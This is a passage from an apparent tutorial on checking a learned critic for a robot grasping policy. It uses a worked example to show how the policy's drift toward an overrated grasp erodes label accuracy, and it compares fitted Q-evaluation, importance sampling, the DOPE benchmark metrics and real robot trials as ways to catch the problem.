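Suppose a test uses equal numbers of recorded pairs of grasps A and B, A and C, and B and C. The critic's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.065, so by the flip formula it labels 86% of the A-B pairs correctly and nearly all of the others. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which looks good enough for training.

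The critic also scores D at 0.95, as before, so D wins every comparison it appears in. The table shows what happens if each pair is two different grasps that the current policy proposes. The policy shifts as in the earlier exploitation loop example, and the critic never changes.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs that include D | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0% | 95% |
| Starting policy | 3% | 92% |
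| Policy after one round | 27% | 64% |
| Policy after two rounds | 72% | 24% |

After two rounds, about three quarters of the labels are wrong, although the critic would still score 95% on the original test.

D causes most of the decline, but the policy also stops proposing C as it improves, which removes the easy comparisons. Among the pairs without D, accuracy falls from 95% to 86% because nearly all of them now compare A with B. Some loss of label accuracy is normal as a policy improves, so the cause of a loss matters more than its size.

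The remedy is to draw a small, fresh set of test pairs from the new policy after each round. At 24% accuracy, the critic would label about 5 of 20 pairs correctly, instead of the 19 expected from the original test. But a random sample can miss a rare action such as D in the first round, when it appears in only 3% of pairs.

### Off-policy evaluation

Running new trials takes time, so researchers have also tried off-policy evaluation, which predicts a policy's performance from old data. *RoboFQE* (2026) proposes it for robot policies that work from camera images, because each new version of a policy would otherwise need more trials.

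One common method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a new critic for the policy under test. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) describes training targets that use the actions this policy would take in the next state. Importance sampling instead reweights the recorded outcomes. If the policy under test chooses action A twice as often as A appears in the recordings, the outcome of each recorded A counts twice.

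The table applies to the starting policy and its next two versions, assuming that fitted Q-evaluation gives the same scores as the original critic. The importance weights are rescaled to sum to one.

| Policy | True success rate | Fitted Q-evaluation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| After one round | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| After two rounds | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

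Both methods give the worst policy the highest estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation repeats the error about D. Importance sampling has no recorded outcome for D, so its estimate for the policy depends only on how often A, B and C succeed.

DOPE, the standard test of such methods, deliberately includes policies that differ from the ones that produced the data. It uses many versions of each policy, saved during training (*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The true values come from running the policies (*Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). DOPE scores the estimates in three ways. Absolute error measures how far they are from the true values. Rank correlation compares the estimated order of the policies with the true order. Regret@1 is the value lost by picking the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. For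 the three grasping policies, the rank correlation is −0.5 and the regret is 0.18, the largest possible for this set.

Work on the DOPE benchmark has not produced a dependable method that practitioners can apply without thought. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) lists energy-based transition models as the best earlier approach on the benchmark, well ahead of fitted Q-evaluation and the other classic methods. These models learn to predict what happens next, and the policy is evaluated by running it in the learned model. Their predictions of what happens after an action like D are still guesses. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early broad comparison, describes choosing a suitable estimator as difficult in itself.

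*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) presents a measure for comparing policies on tasks where the only reward is for success. The measure reliably predicted which of several policies would do better, including on a real robot after training in simulation. That is enough to choose between finished policies, but not to identify which labels were wrong.

### Real trials

Trials on the robot are the only check that supplies new information about unseen actions, but close comparisons need many trials. With ten attempts each, the measured difference between A and B has a standard error of 0.19, almost twice the true difference of 0.10. Even with 100 attempts each, the standard error is 0.06.

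Large errors take far fewer attempts to find. The true difference between A and D is 0.70, and with ten attempts each the standard error is 0.16. The critic predicts that D will lift the mug nine or ten times out of ten, but D would actually succeed about once.

Trials of the whole policy can still miss rare problems. If a robot succeeds in 30 attempts out of 30, its true failure rate could be as high as 10%. The starting policy chooses D only 1% of the time, so D would probably not appear in 30 attempts. It makes sense to test separately the actions whose probability has grown by the largest factor during training. After one round, D's share has risen from 1% to 9% while A's has risen from 33% to 51%, so D would be the first grasp to test.
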